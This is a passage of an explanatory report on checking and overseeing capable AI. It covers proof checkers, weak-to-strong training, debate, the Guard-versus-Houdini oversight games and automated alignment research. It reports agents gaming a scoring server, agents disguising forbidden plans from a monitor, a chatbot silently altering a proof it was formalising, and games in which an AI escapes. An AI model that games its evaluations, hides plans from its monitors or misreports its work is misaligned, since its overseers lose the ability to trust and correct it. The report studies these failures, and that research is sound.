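| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error caught |

The second column of C is wrong, so changing the second digit of r from 0 to 1 lets the test catch an error it had missed. For a matrix of any size, each list of digits can be paired with the list that differs only in the digit for a wrong column. At least one list in each pair catches the error, so at least half of all lists do. Twenty independent tests take about 60 million multiplications and miss an error with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

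This argument makes no assumption about who chose C. A superhuman machine trying to deceive the checker has no better chance of getting a wrong C past the test than a broken calculator does, provided it commits to C before the checker picks r. If it could predict r, it could alter C in a way the test would miss.

Better multiplication methods can reduce the work saved by checking a matrix product instead of computing it, but a wrong product still fails the test just as often. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed in November to have proved that the best possible method for multiplying large n by n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. For n = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, that is only about 5.6 times the n² steps of a check.

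### A weak checker and an unlimited prover

In 1990, Adi Shamir built on work by several others to prove IP = PSPACE, a theorem that extends the idea to a huge class of problems. IP, for interactive proof, covers the problems in which a checker with limited time can verify answers by questioning an untrusted prover of unlimited power. PSPACE covers the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

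The theorem shows that the two classes are identical. For any problem in PSPACE, a prover can convince the checker of the right answer, and no prover can convince it of a wrong one except with a tiny probability. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The checker could never work through every line of play itself, but it can verify a prover's answer.

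The method translates the claim into polynomials, which are formulas such as x³ + 2x. Two different polynomials of degree 10 or less agree at no more than 10 points. If the checker picks one of a million points at random, the chance that a false polynomial matches the true one there is at most 1 in 100,000. A prover that has given a false polynomial must therefore almost always defend a second false claim, this time about the polynomial's value at that point. Each round leaves a simpler claim, and the checker can check the last one by itself.

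The checker needs accurate arithmetic, a modest amount of time, and random choices that the prover cannot predict, but it does not need any insight into the game.

This changes the implications of Yao's worst-case result. Showing that a system has no harmful input may be too hard for a checker working alone. But if a computer can quickly tell whether a given input is harmful, the problem is in PSPACE, and a powerful enough prover could convince a weak checker that the system is safe. The containment proof is unaffected because the halting problem is outside PSPACE.

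Even for Yao's system with 300 yes-or-no inputs, the general method could require the prover to add up results for every combination of inputs, which no physical machine could do. In principle, a checker's weakness doesn't prevent verification, but a real AI system may be unable to find the evidence for its claim even when the claim is true.

### Lean and its kernel

Mathematicians use proof assistants, programs for writing proofs in a language exact enough for a computer to check. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish proofs in Lean, one of these programs.

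A user of Lean writes definitions, a theorem and a proof. Commands called tactics can search for parts of the proof, and an AI model can write the whole proof. Lean turns the proof into a long, explicit argument, and a compact program called the kernel checks that every step follows one of a small set of rules. An argument for "A and B", for example, must contain a proof of A and a proof of B, or the kernel rejects it.

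A faulty tactic or AI model can therefore waste time but can't make a false theorem pass. Users have to trust the kernel and the computer that runs it, but not the much larger software that found the proof. They must also forbid Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets an author skip a step, and unapproved axioms, which are assumptions accepted without proof.

It then no longer matters who wrote the proof. The developers of Lean run a public leaderboard where software checks the proofs outsiders submit. According to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), one company's system had supplied accepted proofs for 40 of 50 theorems from that leading journal by early October.

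But the kernel is itself software and can have bugs. A model rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof gains as much from exploiting a bug as from doing the mathematics, and models such as GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in well-defended programs. More capable models could therefore undermine even this check. Keeping the kernel small leaves less code that could contain bugs, and using several kernels helps as long as they don't share the same bug. In November 2026, Anthropic published a proof about the limits of efficient computation, and Root.cz reports that the proof passed three independently written checkers.

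### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of mathematics from an unreleased model, which it announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026), citing OpenAI's notes, reports that about 42 percent of the main results had Lean versions. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalised results, which is about 42 percent of the manuscripts, so the two figures may refer to different things.

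OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that the company released and formalised in August. The table applies the 42 percent to the 372 problems.

| Release | Problems | With a Lean proof | Without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| October 2026 | 372 | About 156 | About 216 |

OpenAI formalised roughly fifteen times as many results as in August, yet most of the new release lacked a formal proof. Formal checking was no less reliable than before, but output had grown faster than checking. This supports one form of the claim that repair is slower than capability growth, and it happened in mathematics, the field where checking works best.

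OpenAI published the remaining results with a warning that some "could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Within a day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that the company revised another 14. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit with finding the problem, whereas Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

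Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Finding the errors requires reading the manuscripts, some of which are barely readable. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read one about a favourite problem and would have rejected it if they had been handling it as a journal editor.

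AI reviewers can help, but they give no guarantee. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, it found a nontrivial mistake that the company's own review had missed, though the main conclusions survived correction. In another project, twelve rounds of checks with leading models found nothing wrong with a draft before OSVerify found an error. A clean report from an AI reviewer is evidence, but its strength depends on how good the reviewer is, a dependence that Lean removes.

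Outside checks of the formalised results have been patchy. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) examined 38 groups of results and labelled 19 as having a formalised main result, but its labels record which files OpenAI supplied, not whether anyone had run them through Lean. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

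OpenAI's next big announcement was checked more carefully. On 26 October, the company claimed to have solved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory at the heart of particle physics is mathematically sound. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages and the Lean code to about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists confirmed on 10 November that the code addressed the right problem. The committee said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof.

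This is close to what the argument from capability rules out. Five people vouched, with good reason, for a result they had not produced and could not fully follow. They had to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it, and the kernel could check the rest. OpenAI chose the committee, but the committee published the code, so anyone with enough expertise can repeat the check.

### When the statement is wrong

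Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody has to judge whether the statement means what people intended, as the committee did here.

Suppose a programmer wants software that sorts a list of numbers and asks for a proof that the output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The programmer also has to require that the output contains the same numbers as the input. This omission is obvious once somebody points it out, but the kernel can't detect it because it only checks whether the proof establishes the stated requirement.

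Experts make such mistakes often. For the *Annals* dataset, experts wrote and reviewed 50 formal statements by hand, then had AI models audit them. The audit found mistakes in 11. In seven more cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which its theorem was false. According to the dataset paper, another collection, with 3,604 formal statements, has needed 511 corrections. AI found the errors in the *Annals* audit, but people still had to confirm each one.

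A formal proof can also make the informal text beside it seem verified when it isn't. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², when the correct factors are (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, the chatbot corrected the factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but Lean had not checked the proof the user wrote.

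Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change), while the closest Lean result uses five and so proves something weaker. In another, the paper and the code reach different bounds by different methods. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that the model may have produced two distinct proofs.

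In mathematics, a mismatch between a formal proof and its readable explanation is mostly a nuisance. It would matter more in a safety case, where a committee would probably read the explanation but rely on the proof. If the two differed, the committee could approve a system for reasons that nobody had checked.

Most safety properties are also much harder to state than a theorem. Mathematicians agree on what a prime number is, but there is no agreed formal definition of misleading a user or of giving meaningful help to someone building a weapon. Whether a paragraph of chemistry is dangerous may depend on whether a student or a poisoner reads it. Debate, in which two models argue before a weaker judge, is an attempt to extend checking to questions like these.

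Some useful properties can be stated exactly. A developer can specify that a program never writes outside its own memory, or that it sends messages only to addresses on a list. Such rules limit what a system can reach but don't address what its output means, so they are better for containment than for filtering out dangerous advice.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI safety around such checks. They want each system to come with a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof that it meets a safety requirement, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it violates one. The guarantee has three parts: a world model that describes how the system's surroundings respond to its actions, a safety specification that defines the acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that establishes that the system meets the specification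 if the world model is right.

Suppose an AI system manages a tank whose water level must never rise above 10 metres. A simple mechanism shuts the inlet valve whenever the gauge reads 8 metres, whatever the AI system commands.

| Ingredient | In the example | How people can tell whether it is right |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The water rises by at most 0.5 metres a minute, and the valve takes two minutes to shut | By measuring the tank and the valve |
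| Specification | The level never exceeds 10 metres | By agreeing on what counts as a disaster |
| Verifier | The level peaks at 8 + 2 × 0.5 = 9 metres | By checking the proof |

The guarantee holds however clever the AI system is, because the proof relies only on assumptions about the valve and the water. But if a storm makes the water rise by 1.5 metres a minute, it reaches 11 metres and the tank overflows, even though the proof is still valid.

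Probably the most serious objection is that a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of its author's ability, but it can't confirm that a world model matches the world. Critics of formal verification already doubt that anyone can describe biology precisely enough for such proofs. If a superhuman system wrote the description instead, people would have to judge it by its predictions, and a description that has predicted well so far could still have a flaw that appears later.

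Dalrymple and colleagues say that the detail a world model needs depends on the specification and the setting, and that the model need not be complete. Where feasible, they recommend erring on the side of caution by including more possible effects than will occur. For the tank, an engineer could assume that the water rises 1 metre a minute when the fastest rise on record is 0.5. This protects against underestimating a known effect, but it helps less with an effect that nobody listed. For instance, a capable enough system might tamper with the gauge, and the valve would then never shut.

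In 2018, researchers announced Spectre, a set of attacks that exploit the way fast processors guess which instructions will come next. A program could use them to read secrets from memory it had no permission to access, even when the software isolating that memory contained no mistakes. The world models used in proofs about that software had generally omitted these processor effects.

A further objection, that verified systems take too long to build, became weaker in 2026. In 2009, Australian researchers proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code, matched its specification. The proof took roughly 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Models now produce million-line formal proofs in mathematics. Proofs about software involve more tedious cases and fewer deep ideas, but there is little reason to expect models to be much worse at them.

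Making proofs easier to produce strengthens only the verifier. It could help a developer build sandboxes and shutdown systems that a model like Astra would find much harder to break, because a proof can rule out whole classes of software flaws at once. But a proof that a sandbox blocks every listed connection would not show that it blocks one its designers left off the list.

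## Experiments in which weaker overseers supervise stronger models

Proof checking can't determine whether a model gives honest advice. People have to judge that, and they may know less than the model. Researchers who study scalable oversight look for methods that let people or weaker models make such judgements reliably.

Researchers cannot yet test these methods on a system that surpasses people at nearly everything, so they create a smaller gap in ability between overseer and model, using questions whose answers they know. A weak model often stands in for the human overseer. In an early test with people, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) found that participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it.

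### A weak teacher and a strong student

Oversight during training poses a different problem, because developers train assistants partly on human ratings, and some of those ratings will be wrong if people can't judge a model's answers well. The model might learn to repeat the mistakes, or it might learn what the raters intended and perform better than they could. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) tested this at OpenAI in three steps.

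1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. This is the supervisor.
2. Train a large model on those labels, including the wrong ones. This is the student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done. This is the ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

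If the supervisor is right 60 percent of the time, the student 75 percent and the ceiling 80 percent, the share is 15/20, or 0.75. A share of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a share of 1 means the bad labels did not lower its accuracy. The measure is relative, so a student with a high share may still make many mistakes, as in this example, where it gets a quarter of its answers wrong.

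The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging ethics or sentiment | Typically about half, for GPT-4 with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when the gap was small |
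| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 |

Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, probably because a large model has already learned a great deal from its general training and the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Burns and colleagues improved the language results by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median share from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

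The last row of the table is the most relevant to safety, because developers use such predictions of human preference to train their assistants. It is also the worst result, and from it the researchers concluded that ordinary human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models. With a given supervisor, stronger students recovered a smaller share in chess but a larger one on the language tasks, so a wider gap between supervisor and student did not always make results worse.

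When the gap between supervisor and student was large, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned their supervisor's errors. The researchers could tell when to stop training because they had the correct answers. Overseers of a superhuman system wouldn't have those answers, so they couldn't identify the best stopping point or calculate the ceiling or the share recovered. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory: the supervisor must be accurate, its confidence must match its accuracy, and the student must not train on its labels for too long.

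The experiment may also have been easier than the real problem for three other reasons. The large models were trained on text written by people, which already included human-level performance on these tasks, whereas superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. A future model will also have learned a lot about how people think, which could make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors were. Finally, none of the large models had any reason to mislead its supervisor.

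### From 0.23 to 0.97

By 2026, Anthropic was using AI agents to look for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, which ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor and student were small open Qwen models with about 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, respectively. The task was again to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

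Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best share was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in another five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

That is a remarkable score on the kind of task where earlier methods had failed, but it doesn't mean the problem is nearly solved. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, while another leading method worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the team tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the idea badly, though they note that the agents' methods tend to exploit features of particular models and data.

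The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. The researchers had removed the correct answers from the agents' workspace, but agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Some learned the correct answer by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On the programming data, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked.

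None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. The project therefore also tested human oversight on a small scale, with mixed results. The researchers failed to write a measure that the agents couldn't exploit, but they noticed the exploits and could still understand the agents' methods in far less time than inventing them would have taken. The researchers expect the methods to become harder to understand if developers reward agents only for results.

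### Debate before a weaker judge

A developer can try to give a weak judge better evidence instead of learning from its mistakes. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge chooses between them. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to attack, since a capable opponent can point the judge to the weakest part of a false argument.

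Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Debaters could quote from it, and a program marked each quotation that matched the text. For comparison, the researchers tested "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

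| What the judge had | Model judges correct | Human judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| A single consultant | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 93% | At least 89%, based on an earlier study |

The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. Debaters gained more from the added persuasiveness when they were defending the true answer, presumably because the story contained better evidence for it. This result responds directly to the argument from capability, because persuasion could help a stronger system fool its overseers, but in a debate it also helps the side telling the truth.

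Human judges were also fairly good at knowing when they might be wrong. They were at least 75 percent confident in their debate verdicts on about two thirds of the questions, and 94 percent of those verdicts were correct. A committee using debate could act on confident verdicts and investigate the other cases further.

The judges in this experiment lacked information rather than skill. They also had a program that verified quotations, and without it a dishonest debater could have invented a different story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested debate on nine kinds of task, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. All the judges were models, most of them weaker than the debaters.

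Debate beat consultancy on every task, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Even then, the judge would have done better by reading the text. On the other tasks, debate gave a weaker judge little or no advantage over answering alone. These experiments suggest that debate can help a judge who lacks information, but they provide much less evidence that it can help a judge who is less capable than the debaters, which is the problem that matters for overseeing a superhuman system.

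A further test let the model choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. Judges then believed a lone consultant as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With debate, they were much better at rejecting a wrong choice but slightly worse at accepting a right one. Training a model on the judges' verdicts would therefore be less likely to reinforce its errors with debate than with consultancy.

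Kenton and colleagues did not do that training, which is the main purpose of debate and the situation that its theoretical guarantees cover. They also suspect that their judges did poorly because models get more practice answering questions than judging arguments. Results could be better with that training and with more practiced judges.

### Arguments too tangled to judge

Debate has a theoretical weakness that better judges wouldn't remove. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many smaller claims that nobody can find the false one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and one of their examples is testing whether a number is prime.

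Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two enormous primes. The debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The honest opponent may know from a quick test that the number isn't prime. But finding the false claim requires locating a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time for a number like this. An opponent who picks a range at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the right one.

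The judge then has no good rule to follow. If an argument wins whenever the opponent can't identify a false step, liars can win with tangled arguments. If long arguments lose whenever the opponent says there must be an error somewhere, honest debaters can't use them either.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes different jobs for the two sides. The prover splits the problem into smaller claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true instead of having to name the false one. In the example, the estimator could give every claim a probability of 99.9 percent. Across 1,000 claims, that implies one expected error, which is enough to reject the conclusion that the number is prime. To defeat the estimator, the prover would have to show that a particular probability is wrong, which it can't do if it doesn't know which claim is false either.

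The prover may try the same trick again when the debate moves on to one of the smaller claims. The proof limits the resulting error in the estimator's probability to 1/q², where q is the number of claims. The errors over all q claims add up to at most 1/q, or 1 in 1,000 here. The guarantee applies only to arguments whose conclusions don't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. The proof also assumes idealised debaters, so it doesn't establish how language models would behave under these rules.

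### Rating overseers and the systems they oversee

Experiments with one judge and one pair of debaters don't reveal how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this by having many models play against each other in games between a Guard, who oversees, and a Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight. Each model received one Elo rating as a Guard and another as a Houdini. If G and H are the two players' ratings, the Guard's chance of winning is:

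p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on models' answers. They expected skill in a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and finally level off. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player who never makes a mistake can't do better by being cleverer.

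From the fitted lines, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As a group of villagers, work out which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct answer after two models have argued | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw that the Houdini has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
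| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company, in a story narrated by a third model | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimate, but a judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin. The estimates fall further as the capability gap between overseer and model grows. All four are extremely low for a safety measure. For comparison, Engels and colleagues point out that American regulators require aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour.

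The detailed results are less discouraging than the table. In three of the games, general ability improved Guards more than Houdinis, so raising the general ability of both by the same amount would favour the overseer. Backdoor Code was the exception, but stronger Houdinis did better in that game mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. Among the working flaws, those from stronger models were no harder to detect. If designers can't tell when an assumption has failed, overseers should miss more planted flaws as the gap widens, but this comparison did not show that. However, the flaws were simple and often obvious to people.

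Wargames deserves less weight than the other games. Stronger Houdinis hardly did better in it, and the outcome depended on the narrating model's storytelling tendencies. For example, a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, whom the AI tries to manipulate, appeared in 12 percent of the games. The game also involves describing an escape, which is much easier than carrying one out.

### Chains in which each model oversees the next

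A developer might avoid a large capability gap between overseer and model by working in small steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step is easier than having the first model oversee the strongest one directly, but the method works only if every step succeeds.

How much this helps depends on the game. Suppose that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability, and that the Guard has an advantage of A rating points when both players are equally capable. If the developer divides a total gap of D points into n equal steps, the chance that they all succeed is:

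p = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]ⁿ

The table shows the results for a total gap of 1,000 points.

| Number of steps | Gap at each step | Success if the Guard's advantage is 200 | Success if the Guard's advantage is 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 24% |
| 2 | 500 | 2% | 72% |
| 4 | 250 | 3% | 85% |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 84% |

A chain of overseers helps a great deal when the task strongly favours the overseer, but it can't make oversight work when the task doesn't. In both cases, adding steps eventually does harm, because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps in capability between steps. Developers would therefore gain more from finding forms of oversight that favour the overseer, as proof checking does, than from adding steps to a chain.

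In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested a chain of supervision, with two models of intermediate size between the supervisor and the final student. The chain clearly helped in chess, where large gaps between supervisor and student had been the problem. It helped only slightly on language tasks and did not help in predicting human preferences.

### AI researchers that repair known failures

Chains of this kind are central to one defence of safety frameworks. If AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic has reported, it may also speed up the work of keeping models safe, so that this work no longer falls behind. Anthropic gives this as a reason to automate alignment research, the study of how to make models behave as intended.

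The most direct evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). The researchers chose ten familiar failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information, and gave each to a team of five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. For up to 48 hours, the agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on small open models for about 30 minutes at a time, aiming to improve scores on three to five public tests. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

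Each failure also had one test that the agents never saw. The leading method outperformed the original model on all ten of these hidden tests. Its gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly to automated audits in which another model sets up situations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety worked on seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method for one of them. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. But the comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human idea.

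In the experiment closest to a chain of overseers, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on the audit to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The method needed only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was aiming at the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so part of the gain may not carry over to other situations. The two models were also only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

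This is good evidence against the claim that repair must be slower than capability growth, at least for failures that somebody has already described and can measure. Fixes that might have taken a human team months took days. But other parts of a framework also go out of date, such as its list of dangers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't work on a failure that has no test. They also expect progress to slow when failures appear only during days of independent work, because each experiment would then take much longer. Capability research gets quicker feedback, so it could again advance faster than repair.

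A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score, while others copied the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The researchers did not report any method produced by cheating as a success. But the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and the monitor used the same model as the agents, so it could share their blind spots.

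### Errors that pass down the chain

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to assess whether the next is safe. An undetected error in one assessment could allow an unsafe model to help prepare the next assessment.

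Their argument rests on tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is unreliable, such as deciding what an honesty test implies about a model's behaviour after release. Training agents on human approval will reduce the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make errors that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested.

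Even if every study is sound, combining the evidence creates a further problem. Suppose a committee initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model is scheming. It then receives ten reassuring studies, each three times as likely to be reassuring if the model is honest as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 59,000 (1 / (1 + 3¹⁰)). If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may be worth no more than one study, which would leave the probability at 1 in 4. Studies by copies of one model are especially likely to share assumptions. Existing forms of debate don't solve this problem, because they break a claim into logical steps, not pieces of overlapping evidence.

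Scientists make such mistakes too, and later experiments usually expose them. Bowkis and colleagues reply that in alignment this correction may come too late, because the experiment that exposes the mistake could be the release of a dangerous model. Their concern may be too pessimistic about the early links in a chain, where a moderately capable model could reveal an error without causing a catastrophe, but it is harder to dismiss for later links.

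If each step in a ten-step chain is 95 percent reliable and failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). The success rate rises if somebody catches and repairs mistakes before the next step.

| Share of failures caught between steps | Reliability of each step | Reliability of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| Half | 97.5% | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 95% |

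Failures with a common cause change the calculation, as they do for layers of protection. If all ten steps succeed or fail together, the chain holds 95 percent of the time, which is better than the figure in the first row. But checks by models with the same flaw add no protection, and the 95 percent estimate may come from assessments with that flaw.

Much therefore depends on how many mistakes are caught by checkers who don't share the agents' weaknesses. Partly for this reason, Chen and colleagues kept their agents to problems that predefined tests could score, but the earlier Anthropic project showed that agents can exploit such tests in ways their designers didn't foresee. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more direct experiment, in which one team would instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another would try to find them with AI's help.

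## Bank supervision as a test of overseeing a better-informed party

Scalable oversight tries to make a weaker overseer's judgement more reliable. Another reply to the argument from capability is that overseers have never needed to be more capable than those they control. Few bank examiners could run a trading desk, and a bank's staff know far more about its loans than examiners do. Governments still supervise banks through limits, inspections and the power to close them.

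Bank regulation is a useful test of this reply because regulators have tried two opposite approaches. They first let large banks calculate their own safety requirements, then added limits that don't depend on those calculations.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for this reply in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but think the danger comes from power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. A model that designs excellent power stations can change little if it can't sign a contract or open a valve. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power from AI, whereas people who fear superintelligence often concentrate on giving it good aims, because they assume that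 a capable enough system will gain power whatever anyone does.

They also compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than those people. They make exceptions for tasks where speed matters, such as chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing. In a nuclear reactor, engineers let narrow automatic tools handle whatever happens too fast for people, but people still control the plant. The comparison assumes that the AI people use doesn't share the flaws of the system it helps them check.

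Narayanan and Kapoor do not want a person to approve every action, because this removes most of the benefit of automation. Either the person becomes a "rubber stamp" or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, reversible actions, and "least privilege", which means giving a system access only to what its task requires. Several of these measures work without anyone understanding the system's reasoning.

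Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to trust an AI system with important decisions only after it has handled minor ones well. A robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never get more responsibility. But a system that behaves well until it has power would pass every stage of this process. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, partly because developers can inspect a model's internals. This is the weakest part of their case, since nobody has shown that inspection can reliably expose a deceptive model that is more capable than its developers.

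The broader policy in "AI as Normal Technology" is resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm that nobody predicted. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so email filters and browser warnings may stop more fraud than the model's refusals do. A later guide to the essay, published in the newsletter of the same name, contrasts resilience with "the false comfort of prediction". Good backups make a hospital safer even if an AI developer has put its capability threshold in the wrong place.

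### Their position after the incidents of 2026

In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thought AI's unpredictable dangers could justify extraordinary restrictions on companies. They object that restricting access to models depends on a single chokepoint. Rivals can match leading models within months, and one cheaper training method could make the restrictions ineffective.

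Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software security. Automated tools have searched for flaws on a superhuman scale for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more than attackers because they had better access to their own systems. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet, that schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended, and that governments have done little about it. Slow adoption, which reassures them about jobs, offers no protection here, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works.

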